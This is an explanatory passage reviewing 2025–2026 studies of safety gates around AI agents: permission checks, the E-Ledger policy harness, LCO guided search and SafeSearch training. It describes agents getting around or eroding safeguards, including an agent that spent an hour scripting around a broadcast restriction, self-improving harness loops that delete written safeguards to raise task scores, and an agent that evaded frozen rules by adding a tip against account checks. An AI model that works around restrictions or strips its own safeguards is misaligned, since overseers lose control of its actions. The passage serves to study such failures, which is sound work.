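A check that blocks an action can also return an explanation of what was wrong, which makes the agent's next proposal more likely to succeed. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested this on 25 tasks in customer-management software, such as creating a client or sending an invoice.

The full system hides actions that the user has no permission for, checks that each request is complete, asks which customer the user means if several match, and holds multi-step jobs for approval. It completed 23 tasks with no unsafe actions. With these safeguards off, the same language model completed only 17, and in two cases it changed the wrong customer's records.

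When a request lacked an email address and phone number, the full system listed the missing fields, and the language model asked the user for them in its next turn. Without the check, the software returned only a general error, and the model guessed wrong twice before succeeding. The checks added about 1.5 seconds to each action, or a third of the time, but saved rounds of conversation.

The results are weak evidence for gates in general. Sohail and Haider tested their own product with a small, old model, ran each task once, and designed most of the tasks to provoke failures. They also switched off three protections at once, so it isn't clear which one helped. On ordinary tasks with no safety issue, the full system still did slightly better.

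In a larger system, information gave the same benefit, but the gate itself gave a much smaller one. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes E-Ledger, a harness (the prompts, notes and tool rules around a language model) for office workflows. E-Ledger turns a company's policies into code that decides whether to run each proposed action, ask for more information, test something first, or block the action. A separate store holds rules that the office software doesn't reveal, for example that reassigning a laptop also changes its priority.

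| Version of E-Ledger | Tasks completed | Runs without a policy violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Without code approval | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Without the hidden rules | 55% | 85% | 40% |

Removing the gate made the agent less safe and did not change how many tasks it completed. The difference in safety was only one of the 20 test tasks, though. Knowing the hidden rules mattered far more, because it let the agent see which of its proposals would later break a policy.

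The harness also made the agent take more steps per task, but once it had learned the hidden rules, the agent needed fewer steps per safe completion than it did without a harness. With the language model GPT-5.6-Terra, an agent without a harness took 13.3 steps per task and completed 35% of tasks safely, or about 38 steps per safe completion. E-Ledger without the hidden rules took 20.6 steps per task and also completed 35% safely, or about 59 steps per safe completion. It broke no policies, but it completed fewer tasks overall. After E-Ledger had learned the hidden rules, it took 22.4 steps per task and completed 65% safely, or about 34 steps per safe completion.

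### Guided search against repeated sampling

When a gate blocks a proposal, the simplest response is to keep sampling from the same language model until a proposal passes. If a share $s$ of the proposals is acceptable, this takes $1/s$ samples on average. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LCO* that agents should instead search for proposals that are both safe and useful.

Their program first asks the language model to list three to five safety rules for the task. It then generates several candidate actions, scores them for safety, combines the two best, and rewrites the worst. Another model picks the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks the rules, the program stops. The table shows the results in a simulated environment where agents use tools such as email and banking.

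| Method | Unsafe behaviour | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Model calls per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 18.8% | 6.71 | 4.6 | 2.6 s |
| LCO, 1 candidate | 8.6% | 6.36 | 8.2 | 4.5 s |
| LCO, 3 candidates | 4.4% | 6.52 | 24.4 | 9.3 s |
| LCO, 5 candidates | 4.3% | 6.73 | 34.5 | 12.5 s |

LCO with three candidates cut unsafe behaviour by more than three quarters but took over five times as many calls. Going from three to five candidates added ten calls and barely improved safety.

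Wan and colleagues did not measure repeated sampling, but a rough calculation suggests that it would have taken less computation here. If a perfect checker rejected the 18.8% of attempts that were unsafe and the agent could simply start again, it would need about 5.7 calls per task plus the checks. This is a best case, because real checkers make mistakes and a real agent can't take back an email it has already sent. Guidance is more useful when acceptable proposals are rare. If only one attempt in 100 were safe, repeated sampling would need about 460 calls, far more than a guided search at 24. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

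Training can change which actions an agent proposes. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) studied language models that look up documents before they answer. Training such a model only to answer correctly made it search more and give more harmful answers. SafeSearch adds harmful requests to the training and rewards safe, helpful replies to them, with a small extra reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. The table gives the results for the larger of two models on three sets of harmful requests and three sets of factual questions.

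| Agent | Harmful answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 32%, 36%, 87% | 55%, 38%, 39% |
| The same, with unsafe searches blocked | 31%, 31%, 85% | 55%, 38%, 41% |
| SafeSearch | 7%, 3%, 16% | 55%, 40%, 41% |

Harmful answers fell by more than 70% with no loss of accuracy. The gate that blocked unsafe searches barely helped, because the language model could still write a harmful answer from its training or from harmless documents. The trained agent also searched less when the request was harmful, and on the first set the share of answers that involved a search dropped from 73% to 22%. Both models were small (3 and 7 billion parameters), and the AI judge that scored the tests had also supplied the training rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

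### How selecting for performance deletes safeguards

Developers decide which checks to keep, and they often judge an agent by how many tasks it completes. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed another 80. They found that some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they knew the risks.

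One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. The restriction lengthened the search but did not prevent the action. Instructions in a prompt are even weaker, because an agent can lose them when its context overflows. About 81% of respondents considered it effective to enforce important limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting the agent's tool calls or running it in a sandbox.

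Some agents now make these design decisions themselves, rewriting their own harness and keeping a change if the new version solves more test tasks. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) ran 411 such improvement loops to see what happens to written safeguards. In one setting, an agent had to delete outdated entries from a simulated system without touching any still in use. Its four safeguards told it to stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only when necessary, and do a trial run first. In most loops, each round included a proposal to delete one safeguard.

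With a limit of three steps per task, the main language model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. With a limit of four steps, the safeguards did not lower its success rate in the initial measurements. A step limit too low to fit the checks therefore makes them look like the cause of failure, as it did for the shielded rover that had to stop and recharge.

A safeguard's benefits are harder to see than its drawbacks because deleting it changes almost nothing while another safeguard still prevents the harm. In a second setting, where an agent could misuse other people's login details, deleting a safeguard caused new harm in 1.6% of runs when another still offered protection, and in 42% when the deletion left the agent unprotected. About four tasks in a test batch of 40 could reveal the harm, and So and colleagues estimate that four such tasks would have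 about a 6% chance of revealing harm from a deletion that looks harmless.

A stricter statistical test doesn't solve this, because the gain in performance is real. If deleting a safeguard raises the success rate by $G$, and the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per task, a standard significance test on $n$ tasks accepts the deletion with a probability of about

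$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{G\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gain of 10 percentage points and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 23% with 20 tasks, 35% with 40 and 71% with 120. More testing makes it more likely that the loop deletes a useful safeguard. In the experiments, when a key safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected and all six with 40-task batches lost their protection.

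The damage from removing safeguards can appear much later. One harness that had lost three safeguards misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original language model and 57.5% with a weaker one, because the weaker model didn't reliably follow the remaining safeguards.

So and colleagues tested two remedies in the three-step setting. The first freezes the text of the most important safeguard, which tells the agent to ask the owner, so that the loop can't edit it. All six loops stayed protected, and the success rate was 5 percentage points lower. The second accepts a change only if the agent would still be safe after losing any one remaining safeguard. It also protected every loop, but it kept three safeguards and lowered the success rate by 35 points. In the login setting, where the safeguards hardly hinder the agent, the second remedy didn't lower the success rate, but it needed 30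 extra test runs for each safeguard.

Freezing the safety text takes fewer resources than checking each proposed action, but someone has to know which text to freeze. In one loop that froze all the safety text, the agent left the rules unchanged but added a tip elsewhere that advised against extra account checks.
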